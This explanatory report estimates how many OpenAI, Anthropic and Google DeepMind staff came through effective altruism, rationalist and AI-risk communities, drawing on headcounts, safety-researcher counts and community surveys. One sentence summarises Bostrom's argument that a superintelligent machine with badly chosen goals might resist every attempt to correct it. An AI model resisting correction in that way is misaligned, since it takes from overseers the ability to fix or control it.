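# Counting frontier lab staff recruited through effective altruism and AI risk communities

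## The labs, the communities and who counts as a recruit

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have hired people who came to the field through effective altruism (EA), the rationalist community, or books and essays on the danger that advanced AI might pose to humanity. EA is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers, and the rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong. None of the three labs appears to publish how many such people it employs, so anyone who wants a figure has to assemble it from surveys, career advisers' records, membership lists, hiring accounts and press reports. The result depends first on who counts as a recruit.

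### The three labs

OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, promised to develop AI to benefit humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to pay for larger models, released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in October 2025 reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

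Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left in 2021 to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Citing several former employees, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the seven left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology, though some of those sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

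Google DeepMind is Google's main AI research division and makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who wanted to build highly intelligent machines for humanity's benefit joined DeepMind in the early 2010s. It gave them more resources and time than universities could for research on alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). They joined before most of today's AI safety training programmes existed, so those programmes' records cannot include them.

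### The communities and what their members read

Effective altruism (EA) began with a group of Oxford students around 2010. They were inspired partly by the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that a person who passes a child drowning in a pond ought to wade in, even at the cost of a pair of shoes. He said people in rich countries are always in that position, because cheap measures such as malaria nets save lives. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, puts the movement at tens of thousands of people, who give to charities that evaluators recommend or choose their careers for the good they expect to do. This interest in careers connects the movement to the labs. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, named for the length of a working life, gives career advice based on EA principles, and many in the movement came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected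 risks.

The rationalist community consists of the people and groups around LessWrong, a discussion site that the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The site first focused on how to reason better and notice one's own biases. Yudkowsky had already written for years about the danger of machines more intelligent than people, and AI became one of the site's main topics. He also wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction that brought in many teenagers. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read it at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Rationalists and effective altruists often share friends and employers, particularly in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the rationalists have no pledge or membership list, and people can read LessWrong for years without joining anything.

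Two books reached people whom the websites did not. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than its makers, with badly chosen goals, might resist every attempt to correct it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a co-founder of the EA movement, estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, over the next century. He considered AI the largest single source of that risk, at one in ten. Student groups hand out copies of such books. In 2015 somebody gave *Superintelligence* to Marius Hobbhahn in his first week at university, and he later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and is not a frontier lab. LessWrong is a meeting place that also carries technical research on alignment, and some people with no other tie to the community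 read it for the research.

### Why anyone wants the number

Some people credit these communities with staffing the labs' safety teams. 80,000 Hours makes the case in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to field-building, or bringing more people into AI safety. It accepts that the rise of language models explains some of the field's growth but says the field would have grown far less without deliberate recruitment. It cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, in which over 60% of several hundred people in the field named a specific field-building project among the most important factors in their choice of path. Both organisations have a stake in the answer, since 80,000 Hours is one of the projects in question and Coefficient Giving funds it. The Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building gave away more than $150 million in 2025, so it is worth asking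 where the people went.

Others blame the same communities for staffing the race to build more powerful AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and that others should take the lead. Some effective altruists have a more specific worry. Much safety research needs access to the newest models, which the labs own, so a programme that trains people for such research may in practice train them for lab jobs, whatever they first intended, including jobs that make the models more powerful.

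The question has also been part of national politics since September 2026. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading voices in the Trump administration had turned against effective altruism. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that they accused it of promoting AI "doom". The Department of War declared on X that its focus was "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Singer responds to that slogan at length. Neither side has produced a count of lab staff recruited through these communities.

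### Four tests for a recruit

A recruit, in the broad sense, is a lab employee who came through one of these communities or their literature. There are at least four ways to make this definition precise. The last column of the table applies each one to an invented team of 100 people, with invented numbers, to show how much the counts can differ.

| Test | An employee counts if | Evidence that bears on it | Invented team of 100 |
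|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | they have read the communities' material, or its ideas have influenced them | surveys that ask staff what shaped their views | 60 |
| Identity | they identify with one of the communities or belong to one of its groups | membership lists, pledges, event registrations, public statements | 25 |
| Channel | a student group, career adviser, conference, training programme, book or website led them to the job | advisers' and programmes' records, hiring accounts | 20 |
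| Counterfactual | they would not have joined a frontier lab without the channel | their own estimates, or comparison with similar people who missed the channel | 6 |

The influence test counts almost anyone curious about AI risk. Without added conditions about timing and agreement, it includes a researcher who first read *Superintelligence* a year after starting at OpenAI, and one who read the book and thought it was nonsense. Surveys can provide the information needed to apply those conditions, but press reports almost never do.

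The identity test is sensitive to the label's reputation, which affects what people call themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay by a worried sympathiser, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A count by label would miss them even if their beliefs and friends had stayed the same. Daniela Amodei called herself excited about effective altruism on her 2017 wedding website but told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, so whether she is counted depends on the year.

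The channel test requires a traceable link between the channel and the job, such as an adviser who made an introduction, a course that taught the skills for the interview, or a friend from a student group who forwarded the vacancy. A book that changed someone's mind can pass the influence test but fail this one if nothing connects the change of mind to the job. A person's channel also need not match their identity. Someone with no interest in the movement can find a lab job on 80,000 Hours' job board, and a devoted LessWrong reader can get one by answering a recruiter's email. In the invented team, the number who pass at least one of the two tests could be anywhere from 25 to 45.

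The counterfactual test requires a comparison with a life the person did not lead, so the answer is best recorded as a probability. If *p* is the chance that a recruit would have reached a frontier lab anyway, that person adds 1 − *p* to the count, and the total is the sum of these amounts over all the channel recruits. Twenty recruits with an average *p* of 0.7 add 20 × 0.3, or 6. Nobody can observe *p*, and a modest change in it changes the total a lot. With an average *p* of 0.4, the same twenty people add 12.

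Writers rarely say which test they are using. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, but "came from" could mean identity or channel. The statement also covers only early staff, and the company now employs more than 5,000 people. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and supports this, at that point in the text, by saying that Dario Amodei was among the first effective altruists, which is evidence about only one person. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, groups together employees who are openly effective altruists, those who hide it and those who are merely "EA-curious". This combines the identity and influence tests and overrides what people say about themselves.

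The more favorable claims have the same problem. 80,000 Hours says that the field would have grown much less without field-building, but the survey result behind this counterfactual claim only shows what people considered important. A respondent can name a student group among the main factors in their career and still think they would probably have ended up in the same place without it.

### One career under the four tests

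Someone gave Gabriel (Gabe) Wu a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard as a freshman. Harvard had no formal AI safety team, but he joined a group of seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss existential risk. He went to a long workshop in Orinda, California. The following winter he took REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and through it met the people around Constellation, a Berkeley centre that houses several organisations in the field. He then applied for a summer internship at Redwood. After the older students graduated, he became director of the Harvard AI Safety Team. He worked with the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, applied to labs, and joined OpenAI after several people persuaded him to. MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with AI safety mentors, now lists him in its OpenAI Safety Team stream,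 with a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Harvard.

Wu easily passes the influence test because he took part in weekly discussions and workshops for years. The gift of the book is weak evidence by itself, since he does not mention reading it in his account.

His identity is less clear. He ran a student AI safety group, so he belonged to a community in the ordinary sense of the word, but he doesn't call himself an effective altruist or a rationalist in his account. He should be included in a tally of "AI safety people at OpenAI" but perhaps not in one of "effective altruists at OpenAI".

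He passes the channel test several times over, since the Harvard group, Redwood and Constellation could each fairly claim him. If all three reported their alumni at OpenAI and someone summed the reports, the total would include him three times. 80,000 Hours does not appear in his account, so a count from its files alone might miss him.

The counterfactual test gives no clear answer for Wu. He gives a lot of the credit to the Harvard students who noticed him early and kept pressing him to apply for things, and he thinks they made him much more likely to take the bootcamp, but that was several steps before OpenAI. A Harvard mathematician with a graduate degree in computer science had other ways into a frontier lab, and OpenAI hires many people with such degrees who never attended a student discussion of extinction risk. The communities may have changed what he does at a lab more than whether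 he works at one. Had the workshop not existed, the bootcamp might have reached him anyway, so each channel can look dispensable even if removing all of them would have changed his life.

The story also calls for some caution because Wu gave it to a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds university groups and Constellation, and the grantmaker chose the cases to illustrate what such funding can do. The sequence of events comes from a summary that Claude drafted and the grantmaker lightly edited, but the remarks about what mattered most are Wu's. The story is good evidence that careers like this exist, but it can't show how common they are.

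Nanda's case offers more evidence for the counterfactual test. As a student at Cambridge he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety rather vague. A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year made the work seem more concrete and put him in touch with people who did it. After graduating he nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead, one of them at DeepMind, and then joined Anthropic. The Jane Street offer makes a low *p* easier to believe. He has since moved to Google DeepMind, so he would appear twice in a count of everyone each lab has ever hired, but only once in a count of current staff.

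### Three kinds of job

People who credit the communities and people who blame them are mostly arguing about different jobs. A capabilities role mainly produces more powerful or more efficient models, for example by planning larger training runs, selecting training data, or rewriting code to reduce wasted chip time. A safety role mainly produces knowledge or tools that make models less dangerous. Wu has a safety role, and the subjects on his MATS listing include monitoring, interpretability and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Other roles, such as sales, law, recruiting and product support, are neither, but they matter to the count because field-building programmes have begun to look for managers, operations staff and recruiters as well as researchers.

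A person's class depends on their job, whatever their motive for taking it. Someone who joined a lab out of fear of AI and now trains its largest models has a capabilities role. Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and more useful, and people disagree about how to classify that work.

Justifying the credit requires a count of counterfactual recruits in safety roles, and justifying the blame requires a count of those in capabilities roles. The six counterfactual recruits in the invented team could be five safety researchers and one capabilities researcher, or the reverse, and the influence test would still give 60. The split can also change after hiring, since a researcher who joins to study one model's failures may be training its successor two years later.

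## How many people work at each lab, and how many on safety

A count of recruits means little without the size of the staff they joined. A hypothetical 200 recruits would have made up about a fifth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2024 but less than 4% in September 2026. Because the labs have grown so fast, a share only makes sense if the recruit count and the staff count come from about the same date. Dated staff totals are easiest to find for Anthropic, less complete for OpenAI and hard to establish for Google DeepMind.

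### Total staff at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's own figure is the most reliable because it comes from the company's Form S-1, the registration statement required before selling shares to the American public, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company had 5,300 employees at the end of September. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the filing also gives a total of roughly 940 at the end of 2024.

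Most of the other figures come from The Information, a technology news site that publishes organisation charts and headcounts for AI companies. Its charts of OpenAI show about 4,500 employees in both March (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026, *OpenAI*) and July (Palazzolo, 2026, *OpenAI*). The series below starts in early 2023, about two years after Anthropic was founded.

| Lab | Date | Employees | Source |
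|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| OpenAI | late 2023 | 770 | The Information |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | more than 3,000 | The Information |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Palazzolo and colleagues |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | about 4,500 | Palazzolo |
| Anthropic | start of 2023 | 85 | The Information |
| Anthropic | December 2023 | about 300 | The Information |
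| Anthropic | end of 2024 | about 940 | EconoTimes, from the S-1 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | about 3,000 | The Information |
| Anthropic | September 30, 2026 | 5,300 | Nolan, from the S-1 |

The last two Anthropic rows imply that the company added 2,300 people in four and a half months. If it had grown at a constant rate between the two dates in the filing, it would have had about 3,700 people in mid-May, rather than 3,000. Either hiring sped up sharply over the summer or the May figure was already out of date. If the true number was 3,700, a share calculated from 3,000 is almost a quarter too high.

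OpenAI's headcount for late 2026 is much less certain. According to Tetley (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in March that the company wanted to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, citing two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Steady hiring on that plan would have brought it to about 5,900 by mid-July, but The Information's chart still showed 4,500 then, so either OpenAI was well behind its plan or the chart was out of date. TrueUp, a site that compiles data on technology companies, lists 7,000 employees and 90% growth over twelve months, both from an outside data supplier. That is weaker evidence than a reporter's count, but it suggests that 4,500 is too low. A reasonable range for the end of 2026 is 4,500 to 8,000, and a hypothetical 300 recruits would be 3.8% to 6.7% of the company.

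### Google DeepMind and the 2023 merger

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its total headcount but not Google DeepMind's, so there is no official figure to compare with those of the other two labs.

Any count of DeepMind's staff over time would also need a break at April 2023, when DeepMind, a London company with its own staff, merged with Google Brain, a team inside Google's research division. The merger made every Brain researcher a Google DeepMind employee, including those who had no contact with DeepMind's safety researchers and any who were already effective altruists. Google kept moving teams afterwards. Its Responsible AI researchers joined Google DeepMind in April 2024, which enlarged the group that might count as safety staff, and the team behind the Gemini app followed in October, which enlarged the total. None of these changes involved recruiting anyone, so it is safer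 to treat DeepMind up to 2022 and Google DeepMind from 2024 as two different organisations.

Google DeepMind can use Google's lawyers, sales force and data-centre staff, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to hire most of their own. If people recruited through effective altruism and AI risk communities tend to work in research, they will seem to make up a larger share of staff at Google DeepMind than at a rival with an identical research operation, because Google DeepMind employs fewer salespeople.

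### All staff, technical staff or research staff

The right denominator depends on the claim. When Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization", the claim is about the whole company, so the base should be all 5,300 employees, including sales staff. The complaint that these communities staff the race to build more powerful AI is about the people who build the models, so technical staff are a better base. For the claim that the communities supply the labs' safety researchers, the base should be safety researchers alone.

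Outsiders can rarely count these groups separately. *Company Insights*, a profile of OpenAI by the sales software vendor Unify, puts engineering at about 1,480 people, or 56% of staff. Its department counts total only about 2,660, fewer than The Information's figure for November 2025, so the percentage is more useful than the counts. If that share still held at 4,500 employees, OpenAI would have about 2,500 technical staff. Estimating the number of researchers is harder because OpenAI and Anthropic give many researchers and engineers the same job title, "member of technical staff".

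The choice of denominator can matter more than any error in the count. Suppose OpenAI has 500 researchers and employs 100 recruits, all of them researchers. Both numbers are invented. The recruits would be 2% of all staff, 4% of technical staff and 20% of research staff. A critic and a defender could each accurately quote a different figure and seem to contradict each other.

Technical staff also move between the labs. The Information reports that many at OpenAI came from companies with large machine-learning groups, including Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta. Any tally of past and present staff would therefore probably count many people twice, as it would Nanda.

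### McAleese's counts of safety staff

The most detailed public attempt to count safety staff by organisation is Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). McAleese counted full-time equivalents and defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes subjects such as bias and self-driving cars. For each organisation, he preferred a web page listing its researchers, then answers from people who worked there, then publications, and finally LinkedIn's estimates. For the labs, he relied heavily on publications. He collected DeepMind's safety-tagged papers and counted the distinct authors, and he sorted OpenAI's papers by hand before doing the same.

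An author count can be too high because it includes outside collaborators and engineers who helped with a single paper, or too low because it misses safety researchers whose work isn't published. His 95% ranges were therefore wide, and he marked his confidence in the Anthropic figure as low.

He repeated the exercise in September 2025, using Google searches and an AI research tool to find organisations and then checking their websites himself. He used the labs' published research agendas and output to estimate how many people there worked full-time on safety or interpretability.

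| Lab | Technical, 2022 (95% range) | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 (95% range) | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 | 10 (1–20) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 | not listed | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 | 10 (1–20) | 10 |

The 2022 figures for Google DeepMind cover DeepMind before the merger. Non-technical work here means AI governance, policy and research about the field itself. The three labs had 55 of the 277 technical researchers counted in 2022 (about 20%) and 85 of the 620 counted in 2025 (about 14%).

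By these numbers, OpenAI's safety staff fell from about 8% of its employees (30 in September 2022, against 375 employees five months later) to less than 1% (25 in September 2025, against 3,000 or more employees that November). Some of the fall in technical researchers may be real, since in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. But the method probably also misses more people as a lab grows and publishes a smaller share of its work.

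Readers objected to the small numbers in both the 2022 and 2025 counts. In 2022 Zach Stein-Perlman commented that OpenAI had more than the five non-technical safety staff McAleese had listed, and McAleese raised the figure to ten and did the same for DeepMind. After the 2025 count, a reader was surprised at how few technical researchers he had listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese replied that he might be underestimating labs that were growing so quickly, and that his approach could miss large numbers of staff who worked on safety some of the time. Another reader argued that he was counting people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many people who do the same work elsewhere. Readers also asked why his non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not the other labs. He promised to add more of them, and the list now includes OpenAI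 but still has no row for Anthropic, which also employs people on AI policy.

Some people objected that his counts were too high, but mostly for research centres rather than labs. In 2022 a commenter persuaded him to cut several academic and nonprofit groups. In 2025 a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told him that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people he had listed there worked on risks from transformative AI.

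The lab figures are best read as the number of people an outsider could identify as full-time researchers on extreme risks. They are only a rough minimum, because they rest partly on one person's judgement rather than on lists of names. If the records of training programmes or career advisers name more than 40 people doing safety research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, the estimate of 40 was too low.

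### Olson's estimate

In a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She called her picture of the companies' staffing a rough estimate.

An airliner on that route can seat from under 200 to more than 400 people, so the image fits a total well above the 105 that McAleese had listed at the three labs six months earlier. Half a year of hiring could explain some of the difference. Her idea of safety also seems wider than his, since she begins with the technology's errors and its effects on mental health, which his definition excludes. Both estimates can therefore be roughly right, and neither can be used to correct the other.

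Olson also contrasts investment in safety roles with spending on making the systems more powerful. Headcounts capture only part of this difference, since much of a lab's spending goes to computing, not salaries. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' account of the S-1. A lab could have a large safety team with very little computing to use, or a small team with a lot.

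### What happens when other teams count as safety

Many lab employees outside alignment teams do work that makes models less dangerous. Some engineers help with a safety experiment for a few weeks between other projects. Policy staff write the rules on when a model is too risky to release. Security staff protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Trust-and-safety staff detect and ban users who try to commit fraud or plan violence. The labs don't appear to publish the sizes of these groups in a comparable form, so the next table uses an invented lab of 3,000 employees to show how much including them can change the safety headcount.

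| Group added | Full-time equivalents added | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time alignment and interpretability researchers | 40 | 40 | 1.3% |
| 120 other technical staff who give a quarter of their time | 30 | 70 | 2.3% |
| Policy and governance staff | 20 | 90 | 3.0% |
| Security staff | 90 | 180 | 6.0% |
| Trust-and-safety staff | 150 | 330 | 11.0% |

The share ranges from 1.3% to 11% for the same staff, depending on the counting method. Counting each of the 120 part-time contributors as one person instead of a quarter would raise the 11% to 14%. A lab that wants to look careful has good reason to use the bottom row, and a critic the top one.

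There is a strong case for counting security staff as safety staff, because no other precaution works once a model is stolen. But any large software company needs a security team, and much of its work would be the same if nobody had ever worried about dangerous AI. The case for trust and safety staff is similarly mixed, since social media companies had such teams long before ChatGPT. People who spend only part of their time on safety are the hardest to classify, because their managers may not record how they divide their weeks.

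The definition of safety staff affects the share who are recruits, because security and trust-and-safety staff more often come from software and social media companies than from AI safety fellowships. If half of the invented lab's 40 researchers came through effective altruism or AI risk communities and nobody in the other groups did, recruits would be 50% of its safety staff on the narrowest definition and 6% on the widest.

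## What surveys of community members and AI risk workers show

The most direct way to find out how many lab employees came through effective altruism or AI risk communities would be to survey a random sample of each lab's staff, but no lab appears to have published such a survey. Researchers have instead surveyed groups that overlap with lab staff. Community surveys ask people who belong to effective altruism or read LessWrong about their lives, including their work. Field surveys ask people who already work on AI risk, or seem likely to, what brought them to it. Lab employees have probably answered both kinds, but neither was designed to count them.

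### Where community members work

The EA Survey is an open online questionnaire for effective altruists, run every year or two since 2014. In the 2019 edition, Rethink Charity (2019) asked members which broad career paths they planned to follow and let them tick as many as they liked. Of the 1,877 people who answered, 37.8% ticked for-profit work to earn money for donations ("earning to give") and 36.6% ticked work at an effective altruist nonprofit. Someone planning to work at OpenAI could have ticked earning to give or another option, depending on why they wanted the job.

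Of the 1,206 people who answered a question about experience, 103 (8.5%) had at least three years of work or graduate study in machine learning, and 13 (1%) had as much in technical AI safety. The shares were higher among members of LessWrong, at 14% and 4%. A lab looking for researchers in 2019 might have hired from those 103 people, but many of them could have been working on ad ranking or finishing doctorates.

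Rethink Charity's survey asked about one kind of employer, effective altruism organisations. Of the respondents, 207 worked at one, and another 607 had never worked at one but had applied to one or planned a career in one. Some of those 607 may have ended up at labs, but the survey didn't follow them.

The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents and included a question about their main strategy for doing good through work. Research was the most common answer at 18.5%, followed by earning to give at 15%, and 14% were still deciding. These categories don't distinguish frontier labs from other employers, or capabilities work from safety work. A safety researcher at Anthropic and a malaria researcher at a university would both come under research, while an Anthropic engineer who gives away half their salary would come under earning to give.

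The LessWrong census has a similar gap, because its "Computers (AI)" category covers professors, students, start-up founders, safety researchers at nonprofits and engineers who train the largest models. About one in six people chose that category as their field of work or study in each census from 2022 to 2024. *2022 Survey Results* lists 32 people (18.0%), and the figures were 82 (15.6%) in 2023 and 41 (15.4%) in 2024. Skyler, who runs the census, got 558 responses in 2023, about three quarters of them from people who found the link on LessWrong, but only 279 in 2024.

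The 2024 census also came close to the channel test by asking whether respondents had ever got a job, or found an employee, through the LessWrong community. Of the 268 people who answered, 34 (12.7%) said yes, and another 17 thought the community might have been one factor. This is rare direct evidence that people find jobs and employees through the community, at least among those keen enough to fill in its census. But the question combined employers with employees and did not require respondents to say what the job was. The plan for the next census, *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), allowed only three questions on work and education, so adding one about employers would have meant dropping another.

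The largest sample comes from Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose writing has drawn many people to the rationalist community. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports that 5,975 readers took part and about 5,500 let Alexander publish their answers. To protect anonymity, he removes some answers from the public file or groups them into broad ranges. The survey has so many respondents that it is a good place to look for readers who work in AI. But people can read a popular blog without belonging to a community, so a count of its readers at labs would use the influence test, the loosest of the four.

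80,000 Hours runs its own census of people interested in reducing the risks from AI, and since 2026 has collected answers through user accounts on its website. Its definition of relevant work includes some safety teams at big companies but, according to 80,000 Hours, excludes capabilities-focused roles. Someone who joined the field through a student group and now trains models at a lab would not count as doing relevant work. This definition suits a careers service with safety jobs to fill, but it means the census can't help assess the complaint that these communities supply staff for the race to build more powerful AI.

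### From a community survey to a share of lab staff

Suppose a future survey did ask for employers. Its result would still be a share of the community, and the question is about a share of the lab. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

recruits' share of lab staff = (share of community members who work at the lab × community size) ÷ lab headcount

In a hypothetical example, 2% of a community's 10,000 members work at a lab with 3,000 employees. Those 200 people make up 6.7% of the lab's staff. Mistaking the 2% for the community's share of the staff would understate that share by more than a factor of three.

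Of the three inputs, the headcount is the easiest to find, and community size is much harder. Singer estimates that effective altruism has tens of thousands of people, which could mean 20,000 or 90,000. Estimates also depend on how strongly people must identify with a movement to be counted. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28.2% of respondents considered themselves members of effective altruism and another 34.7% answered "sorta", so including the second group more than doubles the count.

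Response bias affects the estimate through the 2% figure. If lab employees are *r* times as likely as other members to fill in the survey, and they make up a share *s* of the responses, their true share of the community is *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). With *s* at 2% and *r* at 2, the true share is about 1%. With *r* at one half, it is 3.9%. The next table uses these values in the conversion for the same invented lab of 3,000, whose staff make up 2% of survey responses.

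| Community size | Lab staff half as likely to answer | Equally likely | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 13.1% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 30,000 | 39.2% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The same survey result could therefore come from a lab where one employee in sixty belongs to the community or from one where two in five do. Sampling error adds much less uncertainty. If 2,000 people answered and 40 of them worked at the lab, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.4% to 2.6%, which would put the middle cell of the table between 4.6% and 8.7%.

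It is hard to guess whether *r* is above or below one. Lab employees may answer less often because they work long hours and may not want to put their employer and their opinions in the same form, particularly since prominent figures in the Trump administration turned against effective altruism. But members who care enough to change careers are also more likely to care about the survey, and the organisers of the EA Survey suspect that less engaged members answer less often.

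The survey's organisers have also measured how much results can depend on where people find the link. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who had first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called 80,000 Hours important in getting them involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. A link that circulated in one lab's internal chat could distort that lab's share in the same way.

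Even with perfect inputs, the conversion gives only the number of members at the lab. This is the identity test, which includes people who discovered LessWrong after they were hired. Adding the results for effective altruists and LessWrong readers would also count people in both groups twice.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

Field surveys avoid the problem of community size because they start with people the organisers know. The two most detailed come from the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It ran the first between September and November 2020, among people who did or wanted to do "longtermist" work, meaning work chosen mainly for its effect on the long-term future. Many of them worked on AI risk, biosecurity or expanding the effective altruism movement.

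Participation was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy staff asked advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and applied AI to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good, who had come to notice since about mid-2017, and who knew the movement well enough not to find the questions strange. Advisers were supposed to recommend someone only if they would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each of them $200, and received 217 completed forms, which probably took about three hours each.

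The main question was about doing good rather than getting a job. Respondents listed what had, since their teenage years, raised their expected positive impact on the world above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, then chose the four things that had mattered most. Open Philanthropy collected 867 of these choices and judged that 45% to 50% clearly had to do with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The others included supportive families and an open-minded temperament.

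Respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, writings and discussion forums had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy scored "slightly helped" as 1, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, and gave the matching negative scores for harm. Respondents also named the three items that had helped them most.

Showing people a list changed the results. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when people answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, partly because it had run the survey and could see who had written what. Of 50 respondents examined more closely, about 20% contradicted themselves by choosing an item from the list over one they had earlier put among their four main factors. A survey asking lab staff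 what led them to their jobs would face the same difficulty, and a list of well-known programmes would probably produce a larger count than an open-ended question.

OpenAI was one of the 34 influences in Open Philanthropy's survey. It scored much better when Open Philanthropy weighted each answer by its advisers' guess at how much good the respondent's career would do, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. Crediting OpenAI with helping them do more good doesn't show how they came to work there. Some may have left soon afterwards, because the survey took place before the departures from OpenAI that led to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy grouped respondents by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for, not by employer.

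Two other results bear on the counterfactual test. Open Philanthropy found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, 68% had studied a science, technology, engineering or mathematics subject, and 39% held a doctorate or were working towards one. People like that have other ways into a frontier lab, as Wu did. Open Philanthropy also asked whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing, but its four measures of influence don't adjust for the answers, so they reflect how much people valued an influence and not how easily another might have replaced it.

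Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* divides the credit by type, using only the answers people gave from memory. Organisations received about 40%, direct contact with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and groups and forums 10%. The 30% for direct contact makes it hard to count recruits by channel, because organisations don't record conversations between friends. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard together received 40–55% of the credit given to groups, so the records of a few universities might cover much of that channel.

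### The 2023 survey and its table of influences

The funder repeated the survey in 2023 with 329 people. Asya, the grantmaker who collected Wu's story, describes them as people working on global catastrophic risks or relatively likely to do so. They included AI lab employees, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents again named the four influences they thought most important to their career path, without choosing from a list. The funder's staff then grouped the answers by hand, which took some judgement.

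| Influence named in the top four | Respondents (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (the staff's label) | 22 | 7% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| – of which LessWrong itself | 12 | 4% |
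| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum, the movement's discussion site | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| – of which its bootcamps, MLAB and REMIX | 7 | 2% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's Oxford centre | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Ten more entries had between five and seven mentions each, among them six for MATS. Respondents could name four things, so the shares overlap.

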